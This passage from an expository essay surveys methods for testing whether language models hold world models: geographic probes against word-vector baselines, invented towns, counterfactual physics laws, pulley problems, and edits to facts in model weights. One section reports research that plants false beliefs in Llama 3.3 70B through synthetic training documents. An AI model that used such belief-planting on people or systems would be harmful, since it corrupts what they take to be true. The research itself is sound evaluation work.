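$$\text{predicted latitude} = \sum_{c} (\text{average latitude of country } c) \times [\text{the place is in } c].$$

The bracket is 1 if the place is in country *c* and 0 otherwise. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the smallest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was left out of training. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model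 itself represents space, because the model might instead represent larger regions that cross borders.

### Repeating the analysis with word associations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with the same places, split between training and test data, and type of probe, but replaced the language model's activations with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers (here, 300) that summarizes which words tend to occur near a given word. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name. No network processes the name, so anything the probe recovers was already available from fixed word associations.

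These averages gave an *R²* of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the set of vectors. But Paris in France and Paris in Texas get the same average, so Barenholtz also used entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers based on the words around links to it and on the articles it is linked with. The table compares entity vectors with Llama-2-7B and with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. Cells with two figures show latitude and longitude. The sets of places differ slightly between columns.

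| What the probe worked from | *R²*, random places held out | Median error | Correlation within countries | *R²*, continents held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | −0.03 / −0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | −0.31 / −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

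A predictor that is given only each place's true country, and always outputs that country's average coordinates, scores an *R²* of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. It beats Llama-2 even though it can't distinguish north from south within any country. An *R²* of 0.9 on this dataset is therefore compatible with a model that mostly represents which country a place is in, and word associations carry a lot of information about a place's country. For example, names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

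The language models compare better on other measures. *R²* depends on squared errors, so placing a few entities on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. The entity vectors match Pythia on *R²*, but their median error is twice as large. The correlations within countries also understate what Llama-2 represents, because a probe fitted to the whole world mainly has to separate countries. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations whatever a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

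When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, *R²* was negative for every representation, so all of them did worse than always guessing the average of the true answers. That is a demanding standard, because the probe never saw the missing continent, so that average could not be calculated from its training data. Always guessing the average of the other four continents would score roughly −0.7 on longitude, using rough central points for the continents, and Llama-2 did hardly better, at −0.64. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, almost halfway round the world. The language models did slightly better on time. With whole periods left out, *R²* for year of death was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, and negative for the static vectors.

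The models may still have a map despite these failures. A probe fitted without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data, and a linear probe might fail at this even if the model had placed the continents correctly relative to one another. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding on held-out items cannot distinguish a world model from word associations, not that language models lack world models. The entity vectors also have an advantage over Llama-2 because they come with the right entity already identified and were computed from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The study does not address interventions or behaviour. Its largest language model has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so current models might do much better on the held-out continents.

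*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why associations produce something like a map. It attributes the geometry to symmetry in how often pairs of words occur together, and finds the predicted structure in both word vectors and transformers.

Even spelling can go a long way. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted coordinates from counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each place name, and got an *R²* of 0.61 for the world, higher than the averaged GloVe vectors. Garg treats this as a floor and asks how much of the remaining range a probe covers. If a perfect score is 1,

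$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

For Llama-2-7B on world places, this is (0.88 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 69 percent. With the static entity vectors as the floor, it would be about half. For places in New York City, spelling alone scores 0.33 and the published probes scored between 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes are not good evidence of a city map. A floor can also strengthen a claim. Garg tested a simple predictor that was given which player placed each Othello disc, but no information about flips. It classified squares as the current player's, the opponent's or empty with 81 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT reached 99 percent.

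### Keeping neighbourhoods out of fine-tuning

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, scored recall and generalization separately. They fine-tuned three open models to describe a location from its coordinates, using descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, and kept whole regions of each city out of the training set. Some versions of the models received the coordinates as text, while others received a continuous encoding designed to give nearby places similar inputs.

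The scores below are for one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, in Los Angeles. They measure how similar the generated descriptions are to the real ones, and higher is better.

| Method | Locations in the training set | Unseen regions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Continuous encoding | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Copying the four nearest descriptions | not tested | 0.521 |

The two versions scored almost equally on familiar locations, so the better generalization of one was visible only in unseen regions. In both cities, all the fine-tuned models beat copying in unseen regions, except those given an arbitrary grid number instead of a position. But the margin was small on a scale where randomly chosen descriptions score 0.441 at familiar locations. A model might also gain a little over copying by writing a vague description that fits many places, because copied descriptions are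 specific.

Los Angeles and London were certainly in the models' pretraining data. Chu and colleagues argue that this contributed little, because two of the three models scored below random descriptions before fine-tuning. But those models had not yet learned to write like Airbnb hosts, so style may partly explain their low scores.

### Invented words and invented people

Inventing the entity is the simplest way to keep it out of pretraining. Linguists have long used nonce (made-up) words for this purpose. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out how a new word behaves. An English speaker who hears "I drank the bottle" understands that the speaker drank what was in it. Larger models made this kind of adjustment even with nonce words. English speakers also hear "the cat is asleep" but never "the asleep cat",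 and from that absence they learn to avoid putting even invented adjectives of this type before a noun. The largest models did not extend this restriction to new words. Even when a word is new, the rest of the sentence is still familiar and may be enough to reveal the answer, as it could be in the bottle example.

With invented people, an experimenter can control every fact that the model learns about them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictional celebrities, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They gave 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. After training with the description first, the largest model was right 96.7 percent of the time when asked for the name, but only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description. After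 training with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

The same models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they do not simply lack the logic. They stored the fact from training in a form they could retrieve in only one direction, like the stored list for Dunmarrow. But the pairing of a name with a piece of music is arbitrary, and nothing else about the composer would help anyone work it out, so failing to reverse it is weak evidence about whether a model can use a rule.

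Later work has found ways around the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model restore them. These methods improve reversal only if the model has to restore the entity that the reversed question asks for. The model's internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in both directions. Correct answers to both the original and reversed questions therefore don't show that a model has a unified representation.

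The reversed question must also have a definite answer. "Orrel is a town on the west road" does not imply that the town on the west road is Orrel, because there may be other towns on that road. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines reversal by the inverse of a relation rather than by swapping the two names. For example, if A is the parent of B, then B is the child of A.

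### An unnamed city and a hundred cities in the Atlantic

A system with a structured world model should be able to combine facts it learned separately. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or compass direction to another city. No single statement identified the labelled city, but together they determined its position. The other cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not simply copy its answers from a nearby city.

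Treutlein and colleagues then asked what City 50337 was, what country it was in and what people commonly ate there, without repeating any of the statements or letting the model write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the labelled cities correctly 56 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions about food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57 percent. A model might often answer "Paris" regardless of which city it was asked about, so the baseline was how often it answered "Paris" when asked the same question about the other labels. GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

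This is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model infer something that no single document contains. It is weaker evidence about how models handle new places, because only the label for Paris was new, and the model already had information about where the city is and what people eat there.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used places that were new in every respect. Park trained small transformers from scratch on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, which appeared only as codes. The seven types of question included the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two line segments cross. The networks never saw coordinates, but a linear probe could recover them from the activations. Park then placed 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. Park took a network that had learned all seven types of question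 and fine-tuned it on questions of one type that included the invented cities.

If the network used a single map for everything, learning where Atlantis was from one type of question should have helped with the rest. Training on angle questions did help with every type. After training on distance questions, however, the network could use the Atlantis cities only in questions about distance. Training on distance questions along with another type often gave worse results than training on the other type alone. When fine-tuning included distances, a probe fitted to ordinary cities misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as when it didn't. As a control, Park trained another network with Atlantis included from the start. It represented those cities as well as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause these failures.

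A network can therefore have a good map and still fail to place a new town on it. The fine-tuning may have caused this failure, as it may have with the inductive bias probe. Park's networks were small and were not trained on ordinary text, so distances may not cause the same trouble in a large language model. GPT-3.5 identified Paris when given distances, although it was also given compass directions and only had to connect a label to a city it already knew.

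### The same world with the names changed

A tester can avoid fine-tuning by putting the facts about an invented entity in the prompt. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) introduces two sets of more than 6,000 linked documents that differ only in their names and dates. Geoffrey Hinton's links to the University of Toronto in one set become Caleb Ardent's links to the University of Metrovale in the other. Its 1,200 questions each require facts from several documents, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain person was born.

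Without the documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names and about zero on the invented ones. The difference measures how much the models gained from knowledge they already had. When Gu and colleagues gave the models ten documents that included the right ones, the models did as well or better on the invented names, so they could combine unfamiliar facts when those facts were supplied. In another task, models had to follow links from one page to another. When GPT-5-mini saw only the links, its success rate was about 30 points higher with real names than with invented ones. Showing it the full text of each page narrowed the gap by 9 points. Real names make many tasks easier, and a score on real entities alone does not show by how much.

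Answering questions from supplied documents is easier than using them to build a model of an unfamiliar domain. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that language models can learn the layout of an invented set of states from examples in the prompt, but mostly cannot use it for a later task. Frontier models that write out their reasoning did better, especially when the states formed a line, but did not solve the task completely.

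### A worked test with nine towns

A tester can combine these methods in five steps. This example tests whether a model can place a new town on a road network and work out its salt price.

1. Choose entities and a property that other facts determine. Three roads leave Kessry and meet nowhere else, and salt costs 60 crowns at the port. On the north road, Halvet is 30 kilometres from Kessry, Corm 60 and Dunmarrow 90, and they pay 90, 120 and 150 crowns. On the east road, Torl is at 10 kilometres, Vire at 40 and Brask at 70, and they pay 70, 100 and 130. The documents state all this but never mention the carters' charge.
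2. Remove the entities from the training data or invent them. Few testers can retrain a large model, so she invents three more towns, Sennet, Orrel and Ulver. She assigns names at random so that the spelling gives no hint of the road.
3. Hold out the whole group. If she left out only Corm, averaging the prices in Halvet and Dunmarrow would give the right answer, 120 crowns. She therefore puts all three new towns on the west road, and the documents give no prices or distances from Kessry for any town there.
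4. Ask for something that follows only from the structure. Separate documents give the distance from each new town to Dunmarrow and to Brask. She asks for the price of salt.
5. Run association baselines on the same documents. One averages the prices of the two towns that appear with the new one, and another copies the price of the nearer of the two.

Orrel is 140 kilometres from Dunmarrow and 120 from Brask. If it were on the east road, its distance from Dunmarrow would put it 50 kilometres from Kessry and only 20 from Brask. On the north road, it would be 230 kilometres from Kessry and 300 from Brask. So it must be on the west road, 140 − 90 = 50 kilometres from Kessry, where salt should cost 110 crowns.

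| New town | To Dunmarrow | To Brask | Price from the structure | Averaging | Copying the nearer town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sennet | 110 km | 90 km | 80 | 140 | 130 |
| Orrel | 140 km | 120 km | 110 | 140 | 130 |
| Ulver | 220 km | 200 km | 190 | 140 | 130 |

The mean error is 47 crowns for averaging and 43 for copying. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 85, 112 and 170. Its mean error is 9 crowns, about 79 percent lower than that of copying, the better baseline. Three towns are too few to rule out luck, so the tester should repeat the test with perhaps a hundred sets of new names, distances and prices.

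These baselines also miss a shortcut. For every town on the east and west roads, the price is the distance to Dunmarrow minus 30, so a model could learn that formula without representing the roads. She should therefore ask how far Orrel is from Sennet. They are on the same road, so the answer is 50 − 20 = 30 kilometres. A model that always adds the two distances from Kessry would answer 70.

If the model fails, she should first check that it learned the distances stated in the documents, by asking for each one with the towns named in both orders. She should then put the same documents in the prompt and ask again. If it now gives the right prices, it could do the reasoning but had not stored the facts in a form it could use. If it gives the right prices but still puts Orrel 70 kilometres from Sennet, it has probably learned how prices depend on distance without learning which towns share a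 road.

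## Testing with properties and laws changed from the real ones

A tester can invent a subject, such as a town, so that the model has nothing to recall about it. She can also keep a familiar subject and change one of its properties or laws. Recalling the real facts then leads to a particular wrong answer, which she can work out before the test. If the model gives that answer, it has probably relied on what it learned about the real world. If it gives the answer that follows from the change, it can't have relied on facts about the real world alone. Researchers call such changes, and the tasks built on them, counterfactual.

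### Gravity with a different exponent

Under Newton's law, the Sun's pull on a planet weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose it weakened with the cube instead, but kept the same strength at the Earth's distance. How long would a planet at four times the Earth's distance take to circle the Sun?

According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance. A model that recalls this will answer √(4³), or 8 years. To get the right answer, it has to go back to the force. A planet moving at speed *v* round a circle of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*r*. If the Sun's pull produces an acceleration of *k*/*r*³, where *k* is a constant, then

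$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{k}{r^3} \;\Rightarrow\; v = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{r}, \qquad T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{k}}\, r^2 .$$

The period *T* is now proportional to the square of the distance, so the planet takes 16 years.

| Question | Recalled answer | Derived answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the year longer at four times the distance? | Yes | Yes |
| How strong is the pull at twice the distance? | A quarter | An eighth |
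| How long is the year at four times the distance? | 8 years | 16 years |
| What happens if the Earth slows by 1 percent? | Its orbit becomes slightly oval and takes it about 4 percent closer to the Sun | It spirals into the Sun within 14 months |

The question about whether the year is longer is useless because the answer is the same under both laws. The question about the pull shows only whether the model has taken in the change. Getting 16 years normally takes a derivation, but raising the exponent in Kepler's law from 3 to 4 happens to give the same period. The spiral is harder to guess because real planets do nothing like it. However, Newton studied inverse-cube forces, so the spiral may also be in a large model's training data. An unusual exponent is safer. If the pull weakened with distance to the power 2.6, the period would be proportional to *r*^1.8, and the planet would take about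 12.1 years.

### Altered rules in the prompt

The simplest way to change a rule is to state the new one in the prompt. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this for 11 tasks, each with a usual version and at least one altered version that requires the same kind of reasoning. For example, models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in other bases. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. Other tasks involved a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, guitars with retuned strings, and logic problems whose premises contradict common sense.

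A model might fail an altered task just because it ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question to check whether the model had understood the rule. For base 9, they asked for the whole number after a given one, such as 20 after 18. A model that passes this check but answers 62 understood the rule well enough to count but not to add.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse than on the usual ones, with some arithmetic scores falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misreading does not explain most of its losses. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. In the logic problems, they were right more often when the correct answer matched what they treated as true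 in the real world. Both patterns suggest that the models relied partly on familiar material. But models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, and Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can reason and recite at the same time.

The models may have done worse partly because the altered tasks were harder. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key might first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. People would probably also do worse on many of these tasks, at least in a hurry. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do well with enough time, but accept that their tests may not have let the models work through the problems fully. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap between its scores on the usual and altered versions but didn't close it.

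### How newer models do

Those models date from 2023 or earlier. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives them more working space. They still have trouble with altered rules, though the evidence is uneven.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When the questions introduced rules that contradict real ones, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". Unless lucky guesses explain the remaining correct answers, that conclusion is too strong, because both models kept more than half of their original accuracy.

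*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates two tasks that people often treat as one. Suppose salt costs 60 crowns on the quay, carriage is one crown per kilometre, and Dunmarrow charges a toll of 5 crowns. Asking what salt would cost in Dunmarrow if the road were 30 kilometres long is an intervention. The model changes one input and recalculates, getting 95 crowns. Now suppose the toll is unknown, but salt cost 155 crowns there when the road was 90 kilometres long. To work out what it would have cost with the shorter road, the model must first infer the toll from the observed price. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect on interventions in computer code but correctly answered fewer than half of the questions of the second kind. A tester who asks only about interventions may therefore miss a weakness in inferring hidden causes.

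In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of events in three imaginary worlds. In one, force equals mass times velocity, so a sled moves only while somebody pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, Decay World, changes the laws in four areas of physics. The models had to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. They passed all three stages in 6 of 15 trials in each of the first two worlds, and in none of the 15 trials in Decay World.

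In Decay World, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got its size wrong because they fell back on a relation from standard physics. The equivalent in the inverse-cube problem would be to say correctly that the outer planet has a longer year, but give its length as 8 years. A test that asked only about directions could have missed these errors. The pass rates are a weaker measure of prediction, because each stage began from the model's own output at the previous one, so a wrong rule at the start could make every later stage wrong. When the models reviewed their own work, they reported no mistakes in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

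Broad questions are harder to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 out of 100, and most models did better on science and technology than on history and society. Some answers drifted back to assumptions that hold only in the real world. But half of the score depends on whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not on whether the links are true. GPT-5.4, which is closely related to GPT-5.5, marked the answers. The test also had no similar questions about what really happened, so we can't tell how much the false premises lowered the scores.

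### Finding out why a model failed or succeeded

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides a counterfactual question into two steps, understanding the change and working out what follows from it. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) has a marking scheme that separates these steps. An answer that mostly ignores the new law gets 1 out of 3, and an attempt to use the law that contains a significant error gets 2. These scores are more useful than marking both answers as wrong, but they don't show why a model ignored the law.

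Suppose a model answers that the planet in the inverse-cube problem takes 8 years. A tester can use the following controls to find out why it gave that answer.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the change | Ask how strong the pull is at twice the distance | It answers "a quarter" |
| Prior knowledge overrode the change | Pose the same problem about beads circling a post, with no mention of planets | It gets this version right |
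| It had too little working space | Allow a longer written solution | The answer becomes 16 |
| The altered problem is harder | Pose an unfamiliar problem of the same length under the real law | It fails this too |

A researcher should also give people both the real-law and altered-law versions of the problem, with plenty of time to solve them. If the change lowers their scores about as much as the model's, it has probably made the problem harder for anyone. If the model understands the change, has enough space to work and can solve equally long problems under the real law, but fails the altered problem even when it is disguised, the researcher has better evidence that the model can't connect the law to its consequences.

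Success on altered problems also needs controls. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained only on synthetic mathematical functions, with no stored knowledge of any real subject, could answer counterfactual questions about those functions from examples in the prompt. A model that succeeds on an altered physics problem may similarly be reasoning from the prompt, without a stored model of physics.

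To test this, she can vary how much information the prompt gives. If the prompt includes the altered law, the formula for acceleration in a circle and the formula for the period, the model needs only algebra to get 16 years. If it includes only the altered law, the model has to work out how force, speed and period are connected. Success with the shorter prompt is better evidence that the model has stored something about how orbits work, although it may have stored a set of formulas rather than anything like a simulator.

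### Altered laws that a model has to discover

A tester can also leave the altered law unstated and let the model find it by experiment. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) changed 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones, for instance by cubing a quantity that the real law squares. They embedded each new law in three systems of increasing complexity, giving 324 tasks. In the simplest system, for example, the model chooses two masses and a distance and sees the resulting force. In the others, it sees only effects of the law, such as an object's motion, and must infer the law from them using known equations.

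GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 72.9 percent of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.0 percent and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, in 5.3 percent. GPT-5 scored 92.4 percent on lightly altered laws in the simplest system but only 29.9 percent on heavily altered laws in the most complex one. Heavily altered laws are both less familiar and more complicated, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to prior knowledge. The models were also sensitive to small measurement errors, and the lowest level of random noise cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15 percent. A tool for running code helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones, which seemed to settle too early on a formula that fitted fairly well.

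*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 22 simulated worlds with stranger differences, including invisible particles, forces that change over time and extra dimensions. Models designed experiments with moving particles, then submitted an explanation of the physics and a program to predict new motions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7 and 36.4 percent. GPT-5.5 predicted motions more accurately but scored slightly lower on average for its explanations, so accurate predictions did not guarantee that a model had identified the right physics. The instructions warned the models that the laws might differ from real ones, which should have made them rely less on prior knowledge.

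Neither set of scores compares an altered law with its original, but *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) does so for 20 textbook laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. It tests models in two settings: choosing whether the original or altered formula applies when given both, and finding the formula themselves. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted exactly the right formula after four observations.

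| | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook laws, both formulas given | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Textbook laws, no formula given | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Recent relations, both formulas given | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| Recent relations, no formula given | 20.8% | 9.7% |

None of the nine models in the study found the exact form of any altered textbook law from four observations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting altered ones. But when Astra had both formulas, it identified the altered textbook laws at least as often as the originals, so its difficulty was in finding the new formula, not simply in accepting evidence against a familiar law.

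Prior knowledge probably helped Astra with the originals more than it hurt with the altered laws. Without any observations, its formulas for the original textbook laws scored 0.64 out of 1 for predictive accuracy. Four observations may be enough to confirm a formula the model remembers, but they give little information about one it has never seen. Astra was unlikely to have memorized the recent relations, but it still found their original versions more often, in 15 of 72 attempts compared with 7 of 72 for the altered versions. These numbers are small, but they suggest the altered formulas are also harder to find for reasons unrelated to memory.

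Requiring the exact formula also understates how well Astra predicted. Given eight preset observations, it predicted new results within the allowed error in 65.3 percent of attempts on the altered recent relations. Zhao and colleagues note that strong models often fit a polynomial instead of looking for a physical explanation. A polynomial can predict well within the range of the observations and fail badly outside it, so a tester interested in structure should ask for predictions outside that range as well as for the formula.

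*PhysGym*, a set of interactive physics problems, controls for prior knowledge by varying how much the model receives. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses 14 simulated scenes with one changed law each, plus one scene with normal physics. The normal scene can show whether a model has learned to report something strange every time.

### Pulleys that look as if they work

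A test can also keep the laws of physics and rearrange a system so that a common shortcut fails. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) does this with pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people picture machines. The mechanical advantage of a pulley system is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight, so with an advantage of 4, a person pulls with a quarter of the force. Systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage, but it depends on how the ropes run.

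The models received each pulley system as code for drawing a diagram. In Robertson and Wolff's first study, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 systems, five times each. The true values ranged from 1 to 5, and some systems had extra pulleys that only changed the direction of the rope. The models were right 23.1 to 26.1 percent of the time, while always giving the same number would have scored 20 percent. Their estimates rose with the true value and were affected little by irrelevant details such as rope thickness. The number of pulleys best predicted their estimates. After controlling for this and other features, the true advantage had a positive effect only for GPT-4o. Robertson and Wolff infer that the models were mainly counting pulleys.

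The second study used 30 pairs of systems. Each pair had a working system and one with the same parts in random positions, and the models had to choose which had the greater advantage. They could not choose by counting pulleys, because both systems had the same number. On average they chose the working system 80.7 percent of the time, with scores ranging from 71.3 percent for GPT-4o to 92.0 percent for Claude 3 Opus. An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), gives 84 percent, which is the average without GPT-4o. The models' explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. For example, GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three.

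A model could do well in the second study just by noticing which diagram was a jumble. The faulty systems in the third study therefore looked properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o chose the working system 55.3 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46.3 percent, an average of 50.8 percent. Each pair appeared in both orders. If GPT-4o had understood some of the pairs, it should have done well on those whichever side the working system was on, but the correlation between its scores for the two orders was −0.28, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its small lead over chance was therefore probably luck.

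Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models represent roughly how the parts are arranged, but not accurately enough to work out how force travels through them. The third study is good evidence that the models can't work out the force. The second is weaker evidence that they represent the arrangement, because recognizing an orderly drawing doesn't require any knowledge of mechanics. The models could also have failed because they had trouble reading the drawing code. A tester could check this by asking which pulleys each rope passes over before asking about force. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

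### Facts changed in the weights

A change stated in the prompt is available to the model while it answers, but a change made to its weights comes with no such reminder. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it gives the price of salt on Kessry's quay as 80 crowns instead of 60. If the model calculates Dunmarrow's price from the price on the quay, it should now give 170 crowns instead of 150, although the edit never mentioned Dunmarrow. Researchers call such knock-on consequences ripple effects. If the model stored Dunmarrow's price separately, it will still give 150. That answer wouldn't prove that the model lacks the rule, because it might have both the rule and a stored price. A better test is to ask about a town whose price was not in the training data, so that the model has no stored price to give.

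In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one false fact at a time. They stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights directly with AlphaEdit, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

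One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, rather than 350 °F. To see whether it affected the model's other answers, the experimenters had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompts and synthetic documents both affected answers to indirect questions like these. Direct editing mostly did not, and often changed one statement or consequence without changing the rest.

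When another model argued against a false fact over several turns, models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually kept it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training models on synthetic documents with the relevant fact stated in the prompt. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the models still gave up the false facts more readily under argument than models trained on synthetic documents in the ordinary way.

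After training on the documents, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the experimenters asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The new law had spread to some related questions without replacing the old one. A tester who asked only for calculations or only for criticism would have wrongly concluded that the change was complete or that it had failed, respectively.

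Even when a model's answer includes a consequence of the false fact, the model may not have derived it. Slocum and colleagues wrote the documents from detailed descriptions of a world in which the false fact is true, including some of its implications. They had to specify what else changes, because an inverse-cube law alone doesn't settle whether the Earth's year stays the same length. But if a document about hotter ovens mentions higher maintenance costs, a later answer about maintenance costs is an accommodation rather than a prediction. Their marking also recorded only whether an answer fitted the false fact better than the true one, so it would have missed the errors in magnitude that Zhang found.

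For a test of novel prediction, the documents should give the altered law and the strength of the Sun's pull at the Earth's distance, but not how a planet's year depends on its distance. The tester then asks how long a planet at four times the Earth's distance takes to circle the Sun, without mentioning the change. An answer of 16 years would be good evidence that the model had connected the new law to what it had already learned about motion. If the model answers 8, the tester should ask again with the altered law in the prompt, as in the test with nine towns.

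## Testing on findings made after training

In the inverse-cube problem, the tester works out the right answer herself. She can also ask about real results that nobody had when the model's training ended. To do this, she collects findings first made public after the training cutoff, describes each study to the model without the outcome, and compares the model's forecast with what the researchers found. For example, she could ask for Dunmarrow's 1890 salt price if the archivist discovered it after the cutoff.

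Even if the cutoff is accurate and the model can't look anything up during the test, the finding may closely resemble older ones, as most of the new proteins in the ESM-2 test did. Many published tests also have a more basic problem because their questions are about scientists rather than what scientists study.

### Forecasting results and forecasting scientists

Suppose the archivist has found a ledger but has not yet opened it. A tester could ask a model several questions about what happens next.

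| Question | What the model needs to know about |
|---|---|
| What price does the ledger give for salt in 1890? | Trade around Dunmarrow |
| Will anyone publish the price by December? | Historians |
| How often will other historians cite the article? | Historians |
| Will an article published by December report a price of 150 crowns? | Both |

Only the question about the ledger directly tests a model of trade. A language model that understands trade perfectly could get the last question wrong, because the answer also depends on whether anyone publishes by December. If it is 90 percent sure that the price was 150 crowns and sees a 10 percent chance that anyone will publish by then, it should put the probability of such an article at 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and answer "no". If the article then appears, the tester will mark the model wrong even though it had the right price.

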